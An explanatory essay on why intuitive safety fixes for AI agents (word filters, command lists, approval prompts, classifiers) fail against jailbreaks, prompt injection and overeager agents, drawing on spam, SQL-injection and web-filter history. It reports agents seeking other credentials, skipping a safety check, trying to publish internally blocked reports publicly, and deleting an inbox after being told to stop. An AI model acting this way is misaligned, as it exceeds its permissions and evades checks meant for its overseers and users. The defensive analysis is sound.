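# Why intuitive safety fixes for AI agents fail under adversarial pressure

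## What are the simple fixes, and who or what tests them?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, to carry out a task. A language model on its own only produces text, but once it has tools, that text can delete a file, send a message or change a database. People new to this risk tend to propose the same few fixes: block dangerous words, list the commands the agent may or may not run, have a second model check the output, ask a person before each step, or tell the model not to do harm. Companies that sell agents use most of these. They work reasonably well, but much less well when a user, an outsider or the agent itself tries to get around them.

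### One harmless task, step by step

People used the word "agent" for some time without agreeing on what it meant. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that speaker after speaker at a conference held by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used it without defining it. Hannah Moran of Anthropic then gave a short definition: "Agents are models using tools in a loop."

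Suppose a user gives an agent access to one project folder and asks it to tidy up. (Anthropic's *Cowork*, the January 2026 announcement of an agent for office work, advertises nearly this task, sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder.) The model runs inside an ordinary program, which first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools with the inputs each one accepts, and the user's request. The model then produces text. In OpenAI's coding agent, as described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), that text is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.

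The model doesn't run tools itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model writes a request, other code carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation. In the folder task, the first call probably lists the files. The program runs it and adds the list to the prompt. The model might then call a tool to open a file with an unhelpful name, create a subfolder, move things in a dozen separate calls, and perhaps delete what look like leftovers. Every result goes back into the prompt before the model produces its next output. The loop ends when the model makes no further call and writes a message telling the user that the folder is in order and fourteen old files are gone.

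Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides tools into read tools, which bring content to the model (such as by listing or opening files), and write tools, which change something (such as by moving or deleting files). Write tools are more obviously dangerous, but read tools carry risk too, because whatever the agent opens becomes part of the prompt, including text that the user did not write and has never looked at.

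Each of the popular fixes belongs at a particular point in this loop.

| Moment in the folder task | What there is to inspect | Fix that sits there |
|---|---|---|
| The program assembles the prompt | The user's request | Keyword filter; instruction to behave, placed in the prompt |
| The model emits a tool call | A command line, or a tool's name and inputs | Denylist, allowlist, human approval, classifier |
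| The program runs the call | The files themselves, as they change | None of the usual proposals |
| The result returns to the model | File names and file contents | Keyword filter or classifier on incoming text |
| The model writes its closing message | A reply in plain language | Keyword filter, output classifier |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, whatever command it runs. It does act at the moment files change, but people rarely suggest it first, and it takes more work to set up.

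### The proposals and what they promise

The easiest fix is to tell the model not to misbehave. A developer adds a line to the system prompt, such as "never delete anything without asking" or "ignore instructions that turn up in documents". A general rule in plain language also applies to situations that nobody thought to list. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes this kind of prompting among the protections that developers can add when they deploy a model. But the safeguard depends on the model it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic notes in its documentation on permissions for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the surrounding program allows.

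A keyword filter blocks text that contains listed words or patterns. It can check the model's input, its output, or both. Its appeal is that the same text always gets the same result, each check takes almost no time or money, and anyone can read the list to see why the filter blocked something. For the folder task, a cautious manager might block any request that mentions wiping a disk or looking up passwords.

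Lists of commands apply the same idea to actions. A denylist blocks the commands it names and lets everything else run, including commands nobody anticipated, while an allowlist lets only the commands it names run and blocks the rest or refers them to a person. In practice, products combine the two. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a common arrangement in command-line agents. Commands on the denylist are refused, those on the allowlist run without comment, and the rest go to an evaluator, usually the user and increasingly another model. Anthropic's version checks prohibitions first, then rules that require asking the user, then permissions, and applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission. Lists are meant to provide a hard stop, because the program will not run a forbidden command however often the model produces it.

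Asking a person before each step sounds safer still, because the person knows things no rule contains, such as which of two nearly identical spreadsheets the accountant still uses. By default, Cowork needs the user's explicit permission to permanently delete a file. This fix depends on people reading what they approve, and Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

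That last figure helps explain the popularity of the output classifier, a trained model that judges whether another model's output is harmful. It is meant to respond to meaning, whereas a keyword filter responds to spelling, and it doesn't tire as a human reviewer does. Starting August 14, 2026, Anthropic made a classifier that reviews tool calls the default in new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, replacing step-by-step approval. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A chatbot's output is its reply, but an agent's output also includes its actions. Bolin points out that an agent's tool calls can modify the machine, and that its main product is often the code it wrote or edited. In the folder task, a classifier that reads only the closing message sees a cheerful summary after the files have already been deleted.

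### What a check inspects, and where the harm is

Apart from the instruction, which inspects nothing, all of these fixes check a description of an action, which may be the words of a request, a command line or a reply. Any harm lies in the action's effect, such as a deleted file or a stranger having the password. Most failures of simple fixes occur because the description and the effect can differ.

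Chen and Lin note that the rules in a list of commands match how a command and its inputs look, whereas what the command does is settled only when it runs. A person at an approval prompt faces the same problem. In Anthropic's own example of such a prompt, the label "Run the test suite" appears above a short command that starts a project's tests. What will run depends on files elsewhere in the project, which the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic's advice for tidying a desktop has the same gap. It says that Cowork will ask before it deletes anything that looks important. How important a file looks depends on its name and contents, but these don't show whether another copy exists, which may determine how important the file is.

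The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* follows a fixed set of instructions to judge an action's real-world impact, beyond the surface text of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. This improves on matching strings, but the classifier still works from text before the action happens, so it can only predict the effect. Those predictions can be good, since most commands that look like deletions are deletions, and filters that read text do stop some harmful actions.

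The same description can have different effects in different places. Deleting the folder "old" is housekeeping on one computer, but on another it destroys the only signed contracts. Several descriptions can also have the same effect, so someone who finds one blocked can try another.

A check can go wrong by letting something harmful through, which is a miss, or by stopping something harmless, which is a false positive. A keyword filter that blocks any request containing the word "delete" can make both errors even when no one is trying to trick it. If a user writes, "Sort these files, but don't delete anything," the filter blocks a harmless request. If another user writes, "Get rid of everything from last year," the filter lets the request through, and the agent deletes that year's tax records.

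Anthropic defines the false-negative rate, or miss rate, as the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, and the false-positive rate as the fraction of benign actions that it blocks. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do damage. It stops 8 of those 10, along with 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is about 5%. Because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones, 50 of the filter's 58 alarms are false, and whoever reviews them will soon learn to approve flagged requests without checking them. A stricter list would catch more dangerous requests but also block more harmless ones, and a looser list would do the reverse.

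### Who, or what, pushes against a check

Rates like these measure how a filter performs on a fixed set of requests. We can learn little from them about how it performs when something is working against it. Three quite different things can work against a filter.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a direct attack because the attacker is the user. They can read the model's answer, rephrase the request and try again.

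In prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a recruiting example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). An employer uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because the model has no built-in way to separate the employer's instructions from the candidate's data. It receives both as text and predicts what comes next. In the folder task, the hidden text could be in a document that someone downloaded months ago.

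People confuse these two kinds of attack often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post about the difference. Official usage is broader, since Vassilev and colleagues include attacks by the user under "prompt injection" and call the planted kind "indirect". The narrower sense, in which the text comes from a third party, is more useful here because it makes clear that the person harmed is often the user. Anthropic names two conditions for a successful injection: the agent can read material from sources other than those the user trusts, and it can take actions that could hurt the user. An agent that tidies a folder of downloads and can also send email meets both conditions.

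The remaining source of pressure involves no attacker. It arises when a check blocks an agent's task and the agent tries something else. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials without asking anyone. In another, an agent found that a safety check had failed before a software release and retried with an option that skipped the check. In a later case that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. None of these agents acted out of malice. The model receives a refusal as one more result, like a missing file or a full disk, and its next output takes that result into account. For this reason, Anthropic returns each refusal with an instruction to look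 for a safer path and not to route around the block, and hands the session to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

Only some harmful actions by an agent belong under this heading. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour, as in the cases above, from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is private, and from a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. A mistaken agent gets through a gap in a check by accident, while an overeager or misaligned one may keep trying until it finds the gap. Willison also separates accidental damage from planted instructions. He worries more about planted instructions, which seems right for an agent that reads a lot of outside material.

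Which fixes can work depends largely on the source of the pressure. User approval does nothing against a jailbreak, since the user wants the forbidden result. A keyword filter on the user's request does nothing against an injection or an overeager agent, because the request is innocent. A line in the system prompt competes with planted text that reaches the model through the same channel. The three kinds of adversary also learn at different speeds whether an attempt worked. A stranger who plants text usually writes it in advance and may never see the result, although David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and the failed ones leave traces that a defender can log. The user finds out with each reply, and the agent finds out within the same session, while it still has its tools.

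## Why do the fixes look sufficient?

Someone who adds a filter to an agent usually tests it. Suppose a cautious manager lists twenty worrying phrases for the filter to block, then types in a few of them. The filter blocks each one, and the manager is reasonably reassured. But the test phrases came from the manager's own list, so any dangerous request the manager didn't think of is missing from both the list and the test.

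### Schneier's law

Cryptographers have known about this mistake for a long time. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier observed that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best in the field, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. In 2004, the writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law and worded it to cover any security system. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everybody even slightly acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher that nobody else can read. Schneier's more specific point is that people try to break their own cipher, fail, and then treat that failure as evidence that nobody can break it.

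A reader of that post cited an example from the documentation of PGP, an encryption program. As a student in the early 1970s, PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, devised an encryption scheme he thought was brilliant. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking. His scheme did no harm, but weak home-made cryptography also gets into products. Schneier's *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* describes one case, the Open Smart Grid Protocol. Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves analysed its non-standard encryption, which Schneier calls laughably bad.

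Schneier links his law to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves. In the original experiments, people who scored at the 12th percentile guessed that they were at the 62nd. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* cautions that part of this effect is regression to the mean: people selected for an extreme score tend to look less extreme on any other measure. Lack of skill can't fully explain Schneier's law, because the law applies even to the best cryptographers. Everyone can think of only so many attacks, and a defence tends to stop all the ones its designer can think of. Schneier therefore trusts an algorithm only after other experts have attacked it for years. He also wants to know what a designer has broken before he believes the designer's assurances, and the manager with twenty phrases can offer neither kind of evidence.

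### Ninety-nine attacks out of a hundred

Suppose the manager is more thorough, collects 100 known attacks, and finds that the filter stops 99 of them. That looks nearly perfect, but the 99% is an average that predicts what will happen only if every attack on the list is equally likely to be used. Attackers can choose which attack to use, so one who knows which attack works will succeed every time. An attacker who doesn't know can go through the list, which takes about 50 attempts on average and 100 at most, and then reuse the working attack wherever the same filter is running.

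Adding more tests can raise the score without making the filter any safer. If the manager adds 900 more attacks and the filter blocks them all, the score rises from 99% to 99.9%, but the one attack that worked before still works.

The score also doesn't measure how well the fix handles attacks that nobody has listed. Suppose an attacker invents new variants, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. These figures are rough, because real attempts aren't independent and a defender who notices a run of failures can step in. Still, defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often do much worse once attackers adapt.

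*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a real score of this kind. Yan wanted to sort an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that one rule about deletion could cover every tool that deletes. Simple keyword matching on a tool's name and description agreed with human annotators about its main action for 78.3% of 120 tools, and a language model agreed for 90.0%. Keyword matching did quite well, given that Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools.

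The 78.3% comes from ordinary tools with ordinary descriptions, so it describes the typical case and can't be used to work out the worst case. A tool's supplier writes its description, and a malicious supplier could make it misleading. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, and concluded that even the language model wasn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

### What a demonstration leaves out

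Most people see a demonstration of a fix and never see its score. In the demonstration, someone asks the agent to delete the customer records, and it refuses. The people watching remember the refusal and don't think about the requests that nobody tried.

*The Psychology of Security (Part 2)* (Schneier, 2008) describes the availability heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Schneier considers this a good shortcut in general, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It works badly here because the demonstration supplies only examples of success. The filter's records have the same bias. A monthly report can include the number of requests the filter blocked, but not the number of dangerous ones it missed, because those look like ordinary requests in the log.

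Ordinary product testing doesn't show whether a product is secure. Schneier points out in *Security in the Real World* that someone testing an encryption product can put a file in and watch it encrypt and decrypt. This shows only that the product works.

A good record over time is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) imagines an engineer whose first three bridges collapse, the third in its first rainstorm. The fourth has stood for a month and survived two storms. Few people would want to drive across it, although that month is at least some evidence that it can withstand ordinary weather. A month without incident is even weaker evidence that a filter works, since it may only mean that nobody attacked it.

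The habit missing in these cases is asking how someone could misuse a system. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) illustrates it with an ant farm that Schneier and a friend opened. It contained no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. The friend was surprised that anyone could send ants by post, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. In another example, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most customers would be pleased at how easy that was, but someone with the security mindset would ask who else could collect the car that way.

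Schneier thinks that this way of looking at things is unnatural for most people, including engineers, because good engineering is about making things work. He also suspects that it is harder to teach than technical knowledge. These are a practitioner's opinions, and several of his readers disagreed, saying that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reader, Pat Cahalan, distinguished engineers, who ask what a flood or a lightning strike would do to a structure, from security specialists, who ask what an intelligent opponent would do to it. People who write denylists usually think about failure the way engineers do. They ask which commands could cause damage, but they are less likely to ask what someone who wants to cause damage will try after the first refusal.

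### Why people think they understand a filter

Psychologists have measured a related kind of overconfidence. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the original experiments in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) summarises the design. Participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

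The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.49), according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that people asked to explain a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may name only one or two correct components, and often don't notice the gaps until they try. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

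One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they replace a hard question with an easier one, and that ambiguous wording contributes to this, since "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions. People seem especially likely to make this mistake with safety filters. "It blocks dangerous commands" states only a filter's purpose, though it sounds like an account of how the filter works. Anyone who spells out the mechanism, which compares character strings with a list, will soon wonder about strings that aren't on the list.

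Applying this to filters is an inference, and having people explain a filter might not reveal its weaknesses to them. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. So trying to explain something may make people more modest in general without showing them a particular gap in their understanding.

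In computer security, people's simplified pictures also affect what they do. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight such pictures, or folk models, among home users: four of viruses and other malicious software, and four of hackers. Users relied on these models to choose security software and decide which expert advice to follow, and the models also gave them reasons to ignore advice. For instance, someone who believes hackers are interested only in rich or important targets has little reason to protect an ordinary home computer. But the operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers used to attack others, look for ordinary home computers. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps of this kind. *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) repeated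 the study in Germany and found eleven models, eight of them similar to Wash's. This qualitative work shows that such beliefs exist and guide decisions, but not how common each one is.

### What users and developers of agents believe

There is little direct evidence about agents. The closest studies, all from 2026, look at permissions and deception, and none had people predict how well a word filter or denylist would work against an attacker.

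Yan's main experiment, the most informative about lay users, put 113 US residents from outside the software industry in charge of an agent for a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model reviewed the actions and passed some to the user. The last group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

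The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the excess actions, while those who decided on every action blocked about 60%. Yet participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them. The simulated day had no real consequences and only 35 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap in blocked actions may not carry over to real use. A late round of recruitment added people only to the rule-writing group, but this does not seem to explain the gap, since Yan found a similar one without them.

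Professional developers are confident as well, at least in surveys. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate their understanding until they have to explain it, as interviews require. The two groups may also just have differed, which the study can't rule out because nobody rated their understanding both before and after explaining. Even in the survey, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. But about a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time.

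Expertise doesn't reliably help. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that only 2.7% of 303 participants identified deception carried out through an agent, and that experts in the relevant domain were more susceptible than others. It attributes the failures to mistaken mental models rather than carelessness. Similarly, Gaviria and Corredor cite an earlier finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of training, but not everyday topics.

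David C reports that many colleagues with web security experience assume prompt injection is much like SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a database query before the user's data goes in. Language models have no equivalent, so people who rely on the analogy may expect a complete fix where none is available. David C also warns against blocking known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword them without limit.

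### Where a simple list does its job

A list has the advantage of being more consistent than a language model. When Yan had a model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels across runs. An auditor can also check line by line that the program enforces each entry on a list. But this check doesn't reveal what the list leaves out, and denylists have omitted even commands that the documentation describes.

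Omissions matter much less when nobody is looking for them. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier separates safety engineering, which deals with random faults, from security, which deals with an adversary who repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at the wrong time. Suppose the filter that stops 99 of 100 listed attacks had a list of accidents instead. If an agent makes 200 damaging mistakes a year, spread evenly over the 100 kinds, the filter prevents 198. The average is the right figure here because nobody is steering the mistakes toward the one kind that gets through. Cahalan similarly pointed out that accidental failures are often far more likely than malicious ones, so the engineer's advice is often more useful than the security specialist's.

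Developers who work with agents already use simple prohibitions this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never give an agent root or sudo access, which lets it run commands as an administrator, and 23.4% said they would never let it delete files. Some interviewees approved most actions in advance but kept particular commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. One described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. A very short denylist can block that request, and its author doesn't need to anticipate a clever opponent.

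Yan begins with a case that lacked such a rule. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. Nobody had attacked the agent, and nothing in the surrounding software enforced her instruction. A simple rule making the mail program refuse the agent's delete requests would probably have saved the messages.

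## What did earlier filters for words and web input teach?

People have filtered profanity, spam and web input since the 1990s, so the record of how simple filters perform is much longer in those fields than for AI agents. Some of those filters are still in use and worth having. Browser makers abandoned others, and programmers found a method for database queries that needs no filter.

### The Scunthorpe problem

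In late 1995, the online service AOL banned the word "breast" from its public areas. It agreed to reverse the ban after several days of protests by breast cancer patients, according to the civil liberties group ACLU's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995). The next year AOL opened in Britain, and residents of Scunthorpe, an English steel town, couldn't create accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. According to Tedium (2016), AOL's customer support told one resident that his town would be called "Sconthorpe" for sign-in purposes.

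This kind of error has been called the Scunthorpe problem ever since. These filters match letters, and the same letters can be an insult, a medical term or part of a place name. In 2003, a new spam filter at the House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Parliament was then debating. In 2024, Facebook's filters reacted to the abbreviation "CP", which can refer to child abuse images or to cerebral palsy, and a charity for teenagers with cerebral palsy lost its page for a year. The usual repair is a list of exceptions, which helps only with words that someone has already complained about. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne, for example, had to add its name to the exceptions on its own free wireless service.

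AOL's workaround also shows that a filter can miss words it is meant to block. Changing one letter got the town's name past the filter, and readers still recognized it. Someone trying to get a banned word through can do the same.

### Coded language

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags that people used to promote eating disorders. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), which describes a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, people mostly stopped using the banned words but switched to new spellings. The 17 restricted tags gave rise to an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107.

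Posts with the new tags drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and they discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did. The researchers couldn't compare these results with Instagram without a ban, so other changes over those years may explain part of the difference. The growth in spellings is harder to attribute to anything but the ban. The researchers suggested leaving the words searchable and showing links to help organisations alongside the results.

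TikTok users do something similar without seeing the list of words they are avoiding. They alter spelling, sound and meaning, according to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). Many of them have nothing harmful to say. The page also refers to years of research on platforms suppressing the language of marginalised groups, whose members have good reason to respell an ordinary word if they expect a filter to flag it wrongly. Innocent users therefore learn to evade a crude filter, as do the people it was meant for.

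### What spammers did to statistical filters

Spam filters improved on word lists by learning from examples. The most popular early kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, and adds up the evidence:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Each $w_i$ is a word in the message. Words more common in spam raise the score, words more common in legitimate email lower it, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. No single word decides the outcome, which keeps the filter from blocking many legitimate emails. But because the score is a sum, a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add harmless words until the total drops below the threshold.

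*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The sender earns a reward for getting a message through but takes a penalty for each change made to it. The sender therefore looks for the set of changes with the smallest penalty that will get the message through, and gives up if that penalty is too large. The researchers tested the model on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, allowing the sender up to 20 changes per message. They then built a second filter that predicted the sender's changes and corrected for them.

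| What the sender does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter that expects this |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from catching four-fifths of the spam to catching none. Its score on untouched messages did not predict this drop. The second filter did very well against added words, but it had a large advantage. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the sender was still planning for the ordinary filter.

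They also let the game run for many rounds, with the sender learning from the filter's latest decisions. When the sender could only add words, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The sender then stopped using them, and they began to look innocent again.

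Real spammers don't have perfect knowledge of a filter. In their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much knowledge spammers need. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had used that trick so much that random words had become a sign of spam. A sender who made educated guesses, using words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. A sender who could also test messages against the filter and try again needed only 30, about four-fifths fewer.

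One of the two filters missed 31% less spam than the other on ordinary mail, but it gave some innocent words much more weight, so those words were more useful to a sender who could find them. Lowd and Meek couldn't tell from accuracy on ordinary mail which filter would better resist attack. More encouragingly, they found that frequent retraining made these attacks less effective, though they described this result as preliminary.

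Email providers can tolerate an arms race of this kind. Dalvi and colleagues note that a single spam message in an inbox is relatively insignificant, whereas losing a legitimate email can be disastrous, so a spam filter should lean towards letting messages through. For an agent with access to files or money, missing a harmful action is often worse than blocking a legitimate one. A deletion that the filter misses may be permanent, and retraining the filter later won't restore the files.

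### Keyword filters on prompts

A keyword filter on an agent's prompts has both weaknesses, as the earlier example of a filter on the word "delete" showed. Misses are a bigger problem for prompts than they were for email, because one request can take so many forms. If a request has ten words, and each has two substitutes that preserve the meaning, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to word it, even without reordering the sentence, misspelling a word or changing language. A filter doesn't have to list them all, since one forbidden word can catch thousands at once, but the person writing the request can choose a wording that avoids that word.

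On Instagram, a new spelling was of little use until other people had learned it. A prompt only has to work on a language model, which copes well with misspellings, paraphrases and most major languages. A change big enough to get past the filter can therefore easily leave the meaning intact for the model, which makes David C's warning about rewording hard to answer with a longer list.

Keyword filters prevent accidents and stop people who copy a known attack without altering it. They are also useful when the exact string is the problem, such as when an agent is about to paste a particular password into an email by mistake.

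### Data that a database reads as instructions

Websites had a related problem with a more hopeful outcome. Most sites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's surname and pastes the answer into a command that finds every customer with that name. Apostrophes in the command mark where the surname begins and ends.

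If the customer is called O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. In an SQL injection attack, someone does this on purpose and chooses the rest of the text so that the database accepts it as a command. Depending on what the website's database account is allowed to do, the attacker may be able to read, change or delete every customer's record.

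The flaw is that the program pastes its programmer's text and a stranger's text into a single string, and nothing in that string shows who wrote which part.

The first public description of SQL injection is believed to be an article by the security researcher Jeff Forristal in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. It was published on Christmas Day 1998, according to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009). Forristal had been examining Microsoft's database, and he wrote that a fellow researcher had reported the flaw to Microsoft and been told it wasn't a problem, according to Motherboard's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away*. In 2002, a researcher found that SQL injection exposed more than 200,000 customers' names and credit card numbers on the website of the clothing company Guess.

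### Magic quotes

The obvious fix is to mark any apostrophe in the stranger's text so that the database treats it as part of the name. Programmers call this escaping, and in many databases the mark is a backslash. PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, had a feature called magic quotes that did this automatically.

Magic quotes began in PHP 2 as an optional setting that saved programmers some typing when they passed form data to one particular database. PHP's developers described it as a convenience, not a security feature. PHP 3 extended it to all input from web forms, web addresses and cookies, and it was on by default in new installations of PHP 3 and 4. It worked invisibly, so many programmers may not have known it was there, and others came to rely on it. PHP's manual eventually described its purpose as keeping beginners' code from being dangerous, although the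 documentation also recommended turning it off.

Magic quotes did stop some attacks, but it escaped text on arrival, before anyone could know where the text would be used, and the right way to escape text depends on its destination. The characters that need care are apostrophes in quoted text within a database command, chiefly angle brackets in a web page, and line breaks in an email header. Even databases differ, because the SQL standard calls for doubling an apostrophe, whereas magic quotes added a backslash. Some character encodings use several bytes for one character, and with these the database could divide the text into characters differently from the function that had escaped it.

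Other parts of a database command have no quotation marks. If a website asks for an order number and pastes the answer into the command as a number, an attacker doesn't need an apostrophe, so escaping apostrophes doesn't stop the attack.

Stored text caused another problem. A website might escape a name correctly when saving it, and the database would keep the name without the backslash. Another part of the site might later paste that stored name into a new command. Magic quotes did not escape it because it had not just arrived from a visitor, and a programmer who trusted the feature had little reason to check.

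Escaping also damaged harmless text. Visitors named O'Brien saw stray backslashes in their names because the site had escaped the text for a database and then displayed it on a page. Programs written for one setting misbehaved under the other.

PHP's core developers decided in November 2005 to remove magic quotes from version 6. That version stalled, so they deprecated the feature in PHP 5.3 in 2009 and removed it in PHP 5.4 in 2012. It took them more than six years to remove the protection after agreeing it was a mistake, because a lot of existing code depended on it.

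### Cleaning up web pages

Web pages also mix data and instructions. A page is text with tags in it, and some tags make the browser run a script, which is a small program. If a site displays a stranger's comment without checking it, a script in the comment can run in other visitors' browsers with the site's privileges. This attack, called cross-site scripting, can collect passwords or anything else visitors type.

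Sites that accept formatted text usually sanitise it by identifying its tags and producing a clean copy. A sanitiser can remove the tags on a denylist or keep only the tags on an allowlist. Leaving a harmless tag off an allowlist might remove the italics from someone's comment, but leaving a dangerous tag off a denylist keeps the site vulnerable. A denylist also becomes less effective over time, because browsers keep adding features that its author didn't know about.

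Early webmail services had to sanitise almost everything, since strangers write most email. CERT/CC's *Web-based email services filtering systems vulnerable to malicous script execution* (2001), a warning from a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes services that checked the body of a message but not the other fields, such as the sender's address. Browsers would run a script from any field that the page displayed. The warning listed three affected services, including Hotmail. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution at the time and advised people to turn off scripts in their browsers.

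Yahoo made the opposite mistake with its webmail. Its software replaced certain command words from JavaScript, the usual language for scripts on web pages, wherever they occurred, even inside ordinary English words. "Evaluate" became "reviewuate", a problem for people applying for jobs, as CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo* reported, and "mocha" became "espresso". In November 2000, a member of a medieval history mailing list asked why he kept seeing the word "medireview", according to Computerworld's *Yahoo reevaluates its mail filters*. One security expert consulted by CBS News considered the practice a reasonable way to keep email secure. Another thought it was just buggy software and pointed out that companies normally block the underlying code and leave the text alone.

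Browser makers then tried to catch these attacks themselves. Microsoft added a filter to Internet Explorer 8 in 2009, and Google's Chrome soon had one as well. Both filters looked for script-like text that appeared in the browser's request and again in the returned page, which suggested that somebody had planted it in a link. They then altered the page or refused to show it. Within months, researchers found that Internet Explorer's alterations could turn harmless text into a working script on sites that had been safe without the filter.

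Microsoft withdrew the filter from its newer browser, Edge, in 2018. It said newer standards protected people better, and cited Content Security Policy, which lets a site tell the browser in advance which scripts it may run. Google removed Chrome's filter in 2019. Its engineers said that people kept finding ways around the filter, that it broke some legitimate sites, and that attackers could use its reactions to learn private information about pages. They had tried to fix these leaks and found it difficult. A filter that acts on what it reads gives attackers another piece of software to attack.

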